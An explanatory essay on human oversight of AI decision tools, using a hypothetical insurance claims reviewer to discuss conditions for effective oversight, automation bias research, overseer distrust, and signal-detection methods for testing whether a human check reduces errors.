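# Human oversight and psychological safety for staff who supervise AI systems they did not design or trust

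## The job of supervising a system someone else built

In human oversight of an AI system, a person watches or checks the system's output and has the means to correct or stop it. The overseer is the member of staff who does this, such as a radiologist who reads scans alongside a detection tool, a caseworker with a risk score on the screen, or a safety driver in a self-driving car. Often one organisation, the provider, builds the system, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work and employs the overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a general shift in which experts in a field stop doing a task themselves and start checking a machine's attempt at it.

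A hypothetical claims reviewer has an ordinary job at a home insurer. Every day she receives 400 claims, each with a recommendation to pay or refuse. The recommendations come from a system her employer bought from a software company, and nobody asked her what it should look for. She settled claims by hand for years before it arrived, and she doubts it because she thinks it refuses too many honest people whose paperwork is untidy. She can accept or override each recommendation, and her name goes on the file either way. If she works eight hours without a break, she has an average of 72 seconds for each claim.

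### When the overseer sees the case

How much the reviewer can change depends on when a claim reaches her. Under approval before effect, nothing happens until she acts, so she can change the decision before the customer hears of it. Allianz uses this arrangement in Australia for small claims for food that spoils in a power cut. According to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, seven AI agents (programs that each do one part of the work) check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud and propose a payout, and a member of staff then makes the payment decision. The company reports an 80 per cent cut in processing and settlement time. It doesn't report how often staff disagree with the agents, which is the figure one would want for judging the human step.

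In live monitoring, the system acts on its own while the overseer watches, and its outputs take effect unless the overseer changes them or halts the system. If the insurer let the system settle claims by itself, the reviewer could pull out a claim that looked wrong or stop the whole run, but any claim she missed would go through.

One way to help the supervisor is to have the system pass her the hard cases, though it can miss those it gets wrong without being uncertain. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 49.7 per cent of claims in its German pet insurance were processed fully automatically in 2025, and staff receive the cases in which the system is uncertain. In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, warns deployers against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations, because such systems often cannot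 reliably assess the limits of their own abilities.

In retrospective review, the overseer checks logs or a sample of finished cases after the decisions have taken effect. She can reopen a claim and have the insurer pay it late, but she cannot undo the weeks a family spent without a working kitchen. The EDPS describes sampling as "inherently retrospective" and adds that a mistake in a case outside the sample may never be found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that review of aggregate performance "scales and sees individual harm late".

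Reviewing decisions afterwards makes patterns easier to see. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each claim has little chance of noticing that wrong refusals cluster among customers with handwritten receipts. Someone with three months of results might see it at once, and could press the provider to retrain or redesign the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm. They expect an organisation to need both, along with a way for real-time reviewers to report problems to people who can change the system.

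People in the field often describe these arrangements as "in the loop" or "on the loop", which causes some confusion. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone without whom the process yields no decision, and a human on the loop as someone outside the normal process who can correct its output. It counts only the corrective role as oversight. Allianz, however, uses "human-in-the-loop" for staff who monitor the AI and can intervene, which fits Baum and Laux's definition of "on the loop".

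A claims reviewer's click may be legally or technically required for every payment, but she may still oversee nothing if all she can do in practice is click. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles that the same person can fill. The reviewer fills both, because she uses the system's recommendation to settle the claim and is also responsible for checking whether the recommendation was any good.

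### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. She can reliably avert a harm only if some action available to her would avert it, she knows the harm is coming and which action to take, she is in a fit state to act, and she wants to.

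**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The reviewer's override button gives her this power only if her overrides take effect. If a supervisor routinely reverses them, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button with a broken wire. How much power is enough depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, Sterz and colleagues suggest it might be enough if the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. By that standard, the reviewer needs her overrides to stand and someone to read her reports.

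**Epistemic access** means that the supervisor knows enough about the situation she has to decide on. She needs to see the customer's documents and to know what the system took into account, where it tends to go wrong, and what will happen if she overrides it. She also needs time to use this information. She does not need to understand the model's mathematics.

In a small workshop study, Faas and colleagues gave 12 people from psychology and computer science, in four groups of three, 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study recorded how people approached the task and how it felt, so it is evidence more about the experience of such work than about how many errors people miss.

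The insurer that employs her also has trouble judging her work. The easiest number to collect is her override rate, the share of outputs she changes or rejects, but it does not show whether she was right to override them. To judge that, the insurer needs her hit rate, the share of wrong outputs she catches, and her false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs she rejects. It can estimate the hit rate by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real ones and checking how many she catches.

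By **self-control**, Sterz and colleagues mean that the overseer can choose any of the courses of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion takes this ability away, and the job itself can too. Their example is a person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander.

The reviewer is at risk of missing a bad recommendation late in the afternoon, at claim number 371, after a long run of sensible ones. She may fall into automation complacency, which is checking a system less than one should because it usually works, or automation bias, which is following its wrong advice or failing to act because it gave no warning. The EDPS's restatement of the four conditions replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override when appropriate, so a deployer could meet every condition on the EDPS's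 list and still have a reviewer too tired to read.

An overseer has **fitting intentions** if she wants to reduce risk, with due regard for everyone the decision affects. The reviewer seems to meet this condition, since she cares about the customers and distrusts the machine. But if her distrust turns into resentment, she may start to reject correct recommendations. Sterz and colleagues also mention overseers who change outputs to feel needed.

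Employers also shape staff intentions. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. Many processed them without proper review, which the EDPS attributes partly to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

The account is a conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues mostly concede its limits. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but leave open how much of it a given job requires, and they say the links between particular working conditions and the four requirements still need a good deal of empirical research. The four requirements are nonetheless a useful checklist for finding faults, because meeting one does not make up for missing another, and a reviewer with good intentions but no access to the documents can only guess.

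On this account, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so a deployer that withholds one of them leaves her less than fully responsible for the task, even if the records name her. People in this position appear to sense that they are less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. Outsiders may still blame the overseer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of a system they had little control over.

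### Distrust of the system and safety in the team

The reviewer's doubts are her own, since trust in a system is one person's readiness to rely on it. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can raise problems, questions and mistakes without being punished or humiliated. It makes voice, the opposite of silence, easier. Voice means telling someone with the power to act about a problem or an improvement.

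A worker can distrust a system without feeling safe to say so, or feel safe to speak up but see no reason to. A reviewer who distrusts the system may accept its recommendations in silence if her last complaint earned her a remark about being slow. A colleague on another team could raise any concern with his manager, but he has none because he thinks the system is excellent. Both let its errors through. Showing the reviewer how accurate the system is would not make it safer for her to object, and a more welcoming manager would not help her colleague notice errors.

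Fear of this kind is hard to place among the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. An override that brings a reprimand is a real option, because the customer still gets paid. Strictly, then, the reviewer has causal power, and the failure must fall under another condition. They place a similar case under intentions, in which an overseer who must file a report after every override lets a wrong output stand because she fears she could not justify changing it. The EDPS treats fear of consequences as a lack of agency and makes the organisation responsible for removing it. That approach is probably more useful to anyone running a claims department, because a manager who sees the problem as one of intentions will look for a braver reviewer instead of addressing the fear.

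Poland's job centres show how little an overseer's own qualities can achieve when the organisation doesn't provide the other things the job requires. From 2014, the centres used a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 data points, and the group determined what help a person could apply for. Clerks could override the tool's result. AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* reports early statistics indicating that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

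Staff are unlikely to have overridden the tool so rarely just because it was right. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent concluded that the system should change. These answers came from offices rather than individual clerks, and a tool can be useless without being wrong, but they do not suggest that staff agreed with the computer 99 times in 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. Some worked around it without openly correcting it, so the override rate probably understates how often they disagreed.

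According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mainly lacked time, and most had too little to consider decisions in detail. They also lacked information. The EDPS lists insufficient training, a lack of clear guidelines on when to override, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a result suited the person concerned. Their authority was limited too, because they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Even an attentive, well-meaning clerk would have faced all these obstacles.

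The pressure that ended the profiling came largely from outside the job centres. The state audit office found that the tool could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the group that received little help. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have set the scope of the data. The government then moved to abolish the scheme.

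## Why careful people miss a machine's errors

The Polish clerks were short of time, information and authority. People who have all three still miss errors in plain view, and psychologists began studying why long before offices used language models. Most of their experiments had pilots, students or doctors work with a system that is sometimes wrong, so applying the results to a claims department takes some care.

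### What automation leaves for a person to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described what happened to operators when industrial plants installed computer control. Designers tended to see operators as unreliable, so they automated everything they could. This left operators to watch the computer and do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

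Bainbridge argued that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer processes more factors than she can, and does so faster, she cannot follow each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to say which answer should stand when hers differs from the computer's.

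This is true of some of the claims reviewer's work. She can read a plumber's invoice, and when a recommendation depends on the invoice, she can form her own view. But the system may recommend refusal because the claim resembles several thousand earlier ones that turned out to be fraudulent. She cannot reproduce that comparison in 72 seconds, or at all, and her impression that the customer is honest is a weak check on it.

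*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the problems Bainbridge had described three decades earlier and concluded that they persisted despite large gains in the technology's speed and reliability.

### Watching something that usually works

Watching is hard even for people who understand what they see. Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

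The half-hour limit applies most directly to a safety driver on an empty road. It applies less directly to the claims reviewer, who has something new to read every 72 seconds. Her difficulty is that most of it needs no action from her.

The reviewer also has other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people handle several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If the phone is ringing and the recommendations have been right all week, answering it is probably the better use of the reviewer's next minute. This habit works until a recommendation is wrong and she misses it because she is looking elsewhere. Bainbridge describes making operators keep a log of readings as a classic way to force them to pay attention, but remarks that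 a person can copy out a number without taking it in.

Rare errors are also harder to spot because their warning signs are more often false alarms. Suppose that 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones come with an unusually short explanation. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, one with a short explanation has a 64 per cent chance of being wrong. If one in 200 is wrong, that chance falls to about 7 per cent. An experienced reviewer will stop to investigate in the first case and carry on in the second, and most of the time she will be right to carry on. So when the provider improves the system, she will probably miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

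### Following bad advice and missing what the system misses

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. The reviewer makes an error of commission if she refuses an honest claim because the screen recommends refusal, and an error of omission if she pays a fraudulent claim because no fraud warning appeared.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could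 fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, or 41 per cent. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six (65 per cent), although the accurate reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

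Declining alertness cannot explain the gap in omissions, because both groups flew the same flights for the same length of time. Competition for attention is a better explanation, though not a perfect one, because students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than the others. Any attention they took away from the gauges did not visibly help them there.

The aid was still worth having, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those without it. But they did far worse than the other students on the events the aid got wrong, and an employer who looked only at the total would miss this.

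According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), researchers reminded professional pilots before a simulated flight that they had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the alert system. The alert system then falsely announced a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

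Working in pairs or knowing about the problem doesn't seem to help much either. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. Some were told to verify every instruction, and some also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error. None of this made a significant difference to how many unannounced events they missed.

Omissions may be harder to guard against than wrong recommendations, because a wrong recommendation at least puts something on the screen to disagree with. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. In some cases, then, they had hardly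 looked at the cancer, rather than weighing the evidence and siding with the AI.

### Seeing the answer first

Seeing a suggestion before thinking about a case can pull a person's judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, describes several examples, including a study in which Agudo and colleagues asked people to assess a defendant's guilt. Participants who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

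Time also affects how much people rely on an AI's suggestion. Cao and colleagues varied how long people could study a problem before seeing the suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time to decide, and they relied more on their own judgement when they had more time to study the problem first. The claims reviewer has no time to study the file first, because the recommendation is already on the screen when she opens it, and she has little more than a minute to decide.

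Asking people to judge first does not remove the problem entirely. When Cabitza and colleagues had doctors do this, some stuck with their first answer, and others became complacent after the AI agreed with them. Showing the AI's answer first raised overall accuracy, but it also made doctors more likely to follow wrong advice. Whether an employer should change the order depends a good deal on how often the system is wrong.

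*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, tries to separate these effects by counting automation bias only where the AI led to an error unlikely to have occurred without it. It found such bias in about 7 per cent of cases. By that strict count, automation bias did not appear to be the main bias. Time pressure brought people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones but did not make automation bias more frequent, although there were perhaps too few cases to detect a difference.

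### Doctors with a wrong answer on the screen

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical result. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system suggested a category for every image. According to HealthDay (2023), the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to rely on the system before its errors began.

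Romeo and Conti report that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI suggested it, but only 19.8 per cent of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of each drop is the loss of the help radiologists had when the system was right.

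The less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a suggested category that was too high, which is an error of commission, but errors of omission were about equally common in all three groups. Experienced pilots may even be more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones, according to a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). An insurer that gives the checking to its most senior staff probably gains some protection against bad recommendations, but it has less reason to expect that they will notice when the system fails to give a warning.

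*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a newer trial that tested whether training in AI would help. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

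Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the faulty set. These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound recommendations. If those three helped both groups equally, the faulty recommendations lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points per case.

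Nobody in the trial worked without the model, so it cannot show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. There was also no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But the result does show that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to faulty advice. The same researchers have since tried a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

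Other estimates are much smaller. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies and produced a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 readings, a pathologist became less accurate by adopting a wrong prediction.

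That is one harmful adoption for every ten errors, from a system that was wrong only 2.3 per cent of the time, which fits poorly with the argument that rare errors slip through most easily. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, however, because they would have got some of those cases wrong without help. The errors also arose naturally, whereas Qazi and colleagues wrote theirs, and nobody knows which kind is easier to spot. Someone setting up a checking job can't use any of these experiments to predict its miss rate.

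### Whether people simply trust machines too much

The claims reviewer's doubts about her system probably do not make her safe from automation bias. Romeo and Conti found in their review that trust matters a great deal but does not account for the bias alone. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, for instance, trust explained at most 24.1 per cent of the variation in how far they relied on the system.

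People also follow systems that they say they do not think highly of. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists judged advice on chest X-rays to be of lower quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it anyway. Skitka's students also trusted their aid too little on average, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

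Effort, as well as trust, affects whether people catch a machine's errors, because checking a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to choose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. People checked more when the researchers told them the system could be wrong. Stressing that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect, so requiring staff to sign off on a decision may not make them review it more carefully.

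Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting easily available evidence. In the strong form, she follows it despite knowing of evidence against it. A reviewer who never opens the customer's receipt shows the weak form. If she opens it, sees that it contradicts the recommendation to refuse, and refuses anyway because she assumes the computer has information she lacks, she shows the strong form. Saving effort explains the weak form fairly well but the strong form poorly, since she has already done the work of checking.

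Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier research by Skitka's group that suggests when each explanation applies. When all the relevant information was easy to reach, people's belief that the computer was superior strongly predicted whether they followed its wrong advice. When information was harder to get, that belief mattered less, and effort and attention mattered more. The reviewer's doubts may therefore protect her much less on a claim with 40 pages of attachments than on a claim with one clear receipt.

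Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no automation bias. Selten and colleagues tested 124 police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan tested 114 people on mental health diagnoses. In both studies, people accepted advice that matched what they already thought and were sceptical of advice that did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied decisions about teachers' contracts and found that participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a Dutch teacher had a similar score.

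Romeo and Conti reply that these studies cannot explain why some people, such as the chest X-ray radiologists, follow wrong advice despite their reluctance. They seem right, but the objection still partly applies to the wider literature. Researchers most often measure how often people agree with wrong recommendations. Unless they also know what people would have decided alone, they cannot distinguish those who would have made the same mistake anyway from those who made it because of the machine's advice.

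### What distrust does

Distrust can lead people to neglect or reject automation that would do better than they do. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, calls this disuse, as distinct from misuse, which is relying on automation too much. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. She also cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

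*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause. They result from the same arithmetic that hides rare errors. Suppose the insurer adds a fraud alarm that flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones. In 25 working days the reviewer handles 10,000 claims, of which perhaps 20 are fraudulent. The alarm flags 18 of those and 499 honest ones, so she opens about 28 false alarms for every real fraud. By the second week she will have learned to close the warning without reading it, even though the alarm could be working exactly as designed.

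Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or override it even though it demonstrably outperforms them. They can then miss out on good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. One possible reason is that doctors disregarded its good answers, though they may also have asked it poor questions.

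### Whether sceptics catch more errors

A sceptical reviewer who rejects more outputs will catch more errors, even if she is guessing. Suppose she reviews 400 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. If she overrides 40 at random, she can expect to catch 2 of the wrong ones and reject 38 correct ones. If she becomes more suspicious and overrides 80 at random, she can expect to catch 4 and reject 76 correct ones. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate have both doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, so she is no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

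The most informative data on people who actually doubt an AI come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI assistant, CORA, with the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

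Doubt protected physicians from CORA's bad advice, but it also kept them from accepting good advice. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the citations, and in 8 of 23 if they did. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the correct answer in 17 of 50 cases if they saw no support, and in 93 of 121 if they did.

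| Physician's view of the citations | Rejected CORA's answer when it was wrong | Rejected CORA's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 65% wrongly accepted, 35% rejected | 23% |
| None supports the answer | 92% rejected | 66% |

Both rejection rates rise steeply with doubt. The rate for wrong answers rises somewhat more (57 points against 43), so the doubters may have been a little better at telling wrong answers from right ones. But with only 25 cases in one group and 23 in the other, that difference is not reliable.

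The physicians' doubts were informative. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But the physicians acted on their doubts too strongly. In the 75 cases above where a physician saw no support and either she or CORA was right, CORA was right in 50, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 40. They would have done better to accept CORA's answer every time. On balance, the overseers' corrections made the machine's answers worse, which is Bainbridge's problem again.

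This study measured doubts that physicians formed themselves about particular answers, so hard questions may have caused both the doubts and the mistakes. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tried to create a general distrust of the system instead, in an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe. They gave some of 92 radiologists negative information about AI and others positive information before the radiologists read mammograms, but this made no significant difference to their decisions. Nourani and colleagues had more success by letting people see a system's weaknesses before its strengths. Those people made fewer errors from relying on the system, but they also underestimated what it could do.

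Skitka's report contains an unreliable hint that sceptics did better. Its table of correlations indicates that students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but its text states the opposite. Even if the table is correct, students who checked their gauges would have noticed more of the aid's failures, so checking could have caused their low opinion of the aid.

On this evidence, sceptical overseers reject more outputs, and some of the extra outputs they reject are in fact wrong. But there is little evidence that general scepticism makes them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A specific reason for doubt, such as a citation that does not support the answer, is more useful, provided the overseer doesn't treat it as proof of an error.

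The claims reviewer's distrust is also specific. She thinks the system refuses too many honest people. If she resembles the police officers who accepted whatever matched their own view, she will quickly spot a wrongful refusal but miss a recommendation to pay a fraudulent claim from a pleasant customer with untidy paperwork.

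## Testing whether a human check works

The home insurer can't learn from these experiments how many errors its own reviewer will miss, so it has to test her on its own claims. A checklist would be cheaper. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe how an auditor might use one to confirm that the overseer has had training, has been warned about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, she instead supervises the system for a set period while someone records which wrong outputs she detects and whether she corrects them.

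A reviewer could satisfy every item on such a checklist and still catch no errors. A test could reveal this, but tests need money and people who know how to run studies, results from one office may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt. An insurer whose system decides whether families can afford repairs should probably run one even when the checklist leaves no doubt.

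The insurer also has to decide what the test should show. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards: the overseer can take over when the system fails, she can detect its errors, or she and the system together can do better than either would alone. The insurer needs to know at least whether its reviewer detects errors and whether customers receive fewer wrong decisions with her review than without it.

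### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for doubt

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study jobs such as watching a radar screen, where a faint echo might be an aircraft or noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Each recommendation leaves the reviewer with some doubt. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but a wrong one can look sensible and a right one can look odd. The reviewer overrides a recommendation when her doubt passes a threshold.

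The theory separates how well she tells wrong recommendations from right ones (her sensitivity, d′) from how much doubt she needs before she acts (her criterion, c). Both come from her hit rate, H, and her false-alarm rate, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(5%) is −1.645. If d′ is zero, she is guessing. If c is above zero, she leans towards accepting.

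Suppose the system is wrong on 2 per cent of claims, or 8 of the 400 she receives each day. She catches 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and overturns 5 per cent of the right ones. Her d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, which is much better than chance, and her c of about 0.70 means she leans towards accepting recommendations.

On an average day she corrects about 5 of the 8 errors but overturns about 20 of the 392 right recommendations. That leaves 3 errors she missed and 20 she introduced, so customers receive about 23 wrong decisions instead of 8.

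There are 49 right recommendations for every wrong one, so a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At her current rates of overturning right and wrong recommendations, she would reduce the number of errors only if the system were wrong more than 7.7 per cent of the time. To reduce errors at the system's present error rate, she would have to overturn fewer than 1.2 per cent of right recommendations. An insurer that buys a better system can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if the reviewer performs as before.

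She could also demand more evidence before she overrides. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. In a simplified form, she should override when what she sees is at least β times as likely to accompany a wrong recommendation as a right one, where

β = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed error)

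If both mistakes are equally bad, β is 49, and the best criterion is ln(β)/d′, or about 2.05. At that threshold she would override only one or two claims a day, and 7.4 wrong decisions would remain. With her present ability to tell correct decisions from wrong ones, she can remove at most about half an error a day.

### What an error costs

A wrong refusal may leave a family without a kitchen for weeks, while a wrong override may mean one needless payment. Suppose a missed error costs £5,000 and a wrong override £250. Without a check, the 8 errors cost £40,000 a day. With it, the 3.2 missed errors cost £16,000 and the 19.6 wrong overrides cost £4,900, so the daily total falls to £20,900 even though the number of errors nearly triples.

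Ignoring her salary, the check is worth having if a missed error costs more than about four times as much as a wrong override. Her present threshold is best for her level of skill when that ratio is around 13, and she should be more suspicious if it is higher.

The result depends on whose losses the insurer counts. The insurer loses money when it pays a fraudulent claim, but when it refuses an honest one, most of the loss falls on the customer and may never appear in the insurer's accounts. A finance department that uses only the insurer's figures will set a threshold that suits the insurer, and the reviewer will look too lenient.

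An override can also send the claim to a colleague for a second look instead of changing the decision. The reviewer would refer about 24 claims a day. Suppose the colleague agrees with 80 per cent of the referrals that are right and 10 per cent of those that are wrong. About 6 wrong decisions would remain, fewer than with no check, but at 15 minutes for each referral the colleague would need about six hours a day. The estimate of 6 also assumes that the colleague judges independently. If the same untidy paperwork misleads them both, the colleague will confirm more of the reviewer's mistakes.

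| Arrangement, per 400 claims | Errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Reviewer with H of 60% and F of 5% | 4.8 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Same sensitivity, with the threshold that leaves fewest errors | 1.1 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Override triggers a second look | 3.8 | 2.0 | 6.1 |

### Testing the check before launch

To use these formulas, the insurer needs claims for which it knows the right answer. A reasonable procedure is as follows:

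1. Two experienced claims handlers independently settle several hundred past claims without seeing the system's recommendations. The insurer treats their shared answer as correct and sets aside the claims on which they disagree.
2. The insurer runs the system on those claims to learn how often it is wrong by itself.
3. Reviewers who have not seen the claims settle some of them unaided and others with the system, using the real screen and taking 72 seconds each.
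4. An analyst calculates H and F from the assisted claims and applies them to the error rate the insurer expects in live work.

Before testing a human check, managers should write down which results would make them change or abandon it. Otherwise they can justify almost any result afterwards, a risk that Langer, Lazar and Baum raise about audits in general.

The claims on which the handlers disagree are worth examining separately. If two experts cannot agree on whether a refusal was fair, the insurer cannot score the reviewer on it. Many such claims would suggest that the insurer has not decided what it wants her to enforce.

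A pilot should also include cases the system gets wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten patients, with and without various forms of AI help. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent, even when accompanying notes on the data did not support the prediction. A hospital that piloted the tool only on typical cases would have seen the improvement but missed this decline.

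The test also needs correct outputs that look surprising. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, point out that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. They place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so candidates have to catch the errors without flagging the true statements.

When a test has few planted errors, a reviewer will often catch all or none of them, and z is infinite for hit rates of 0 and 100 per cent. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches five out of five then gets a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92 per cent, which is a more believable estimate than 100 per cent.

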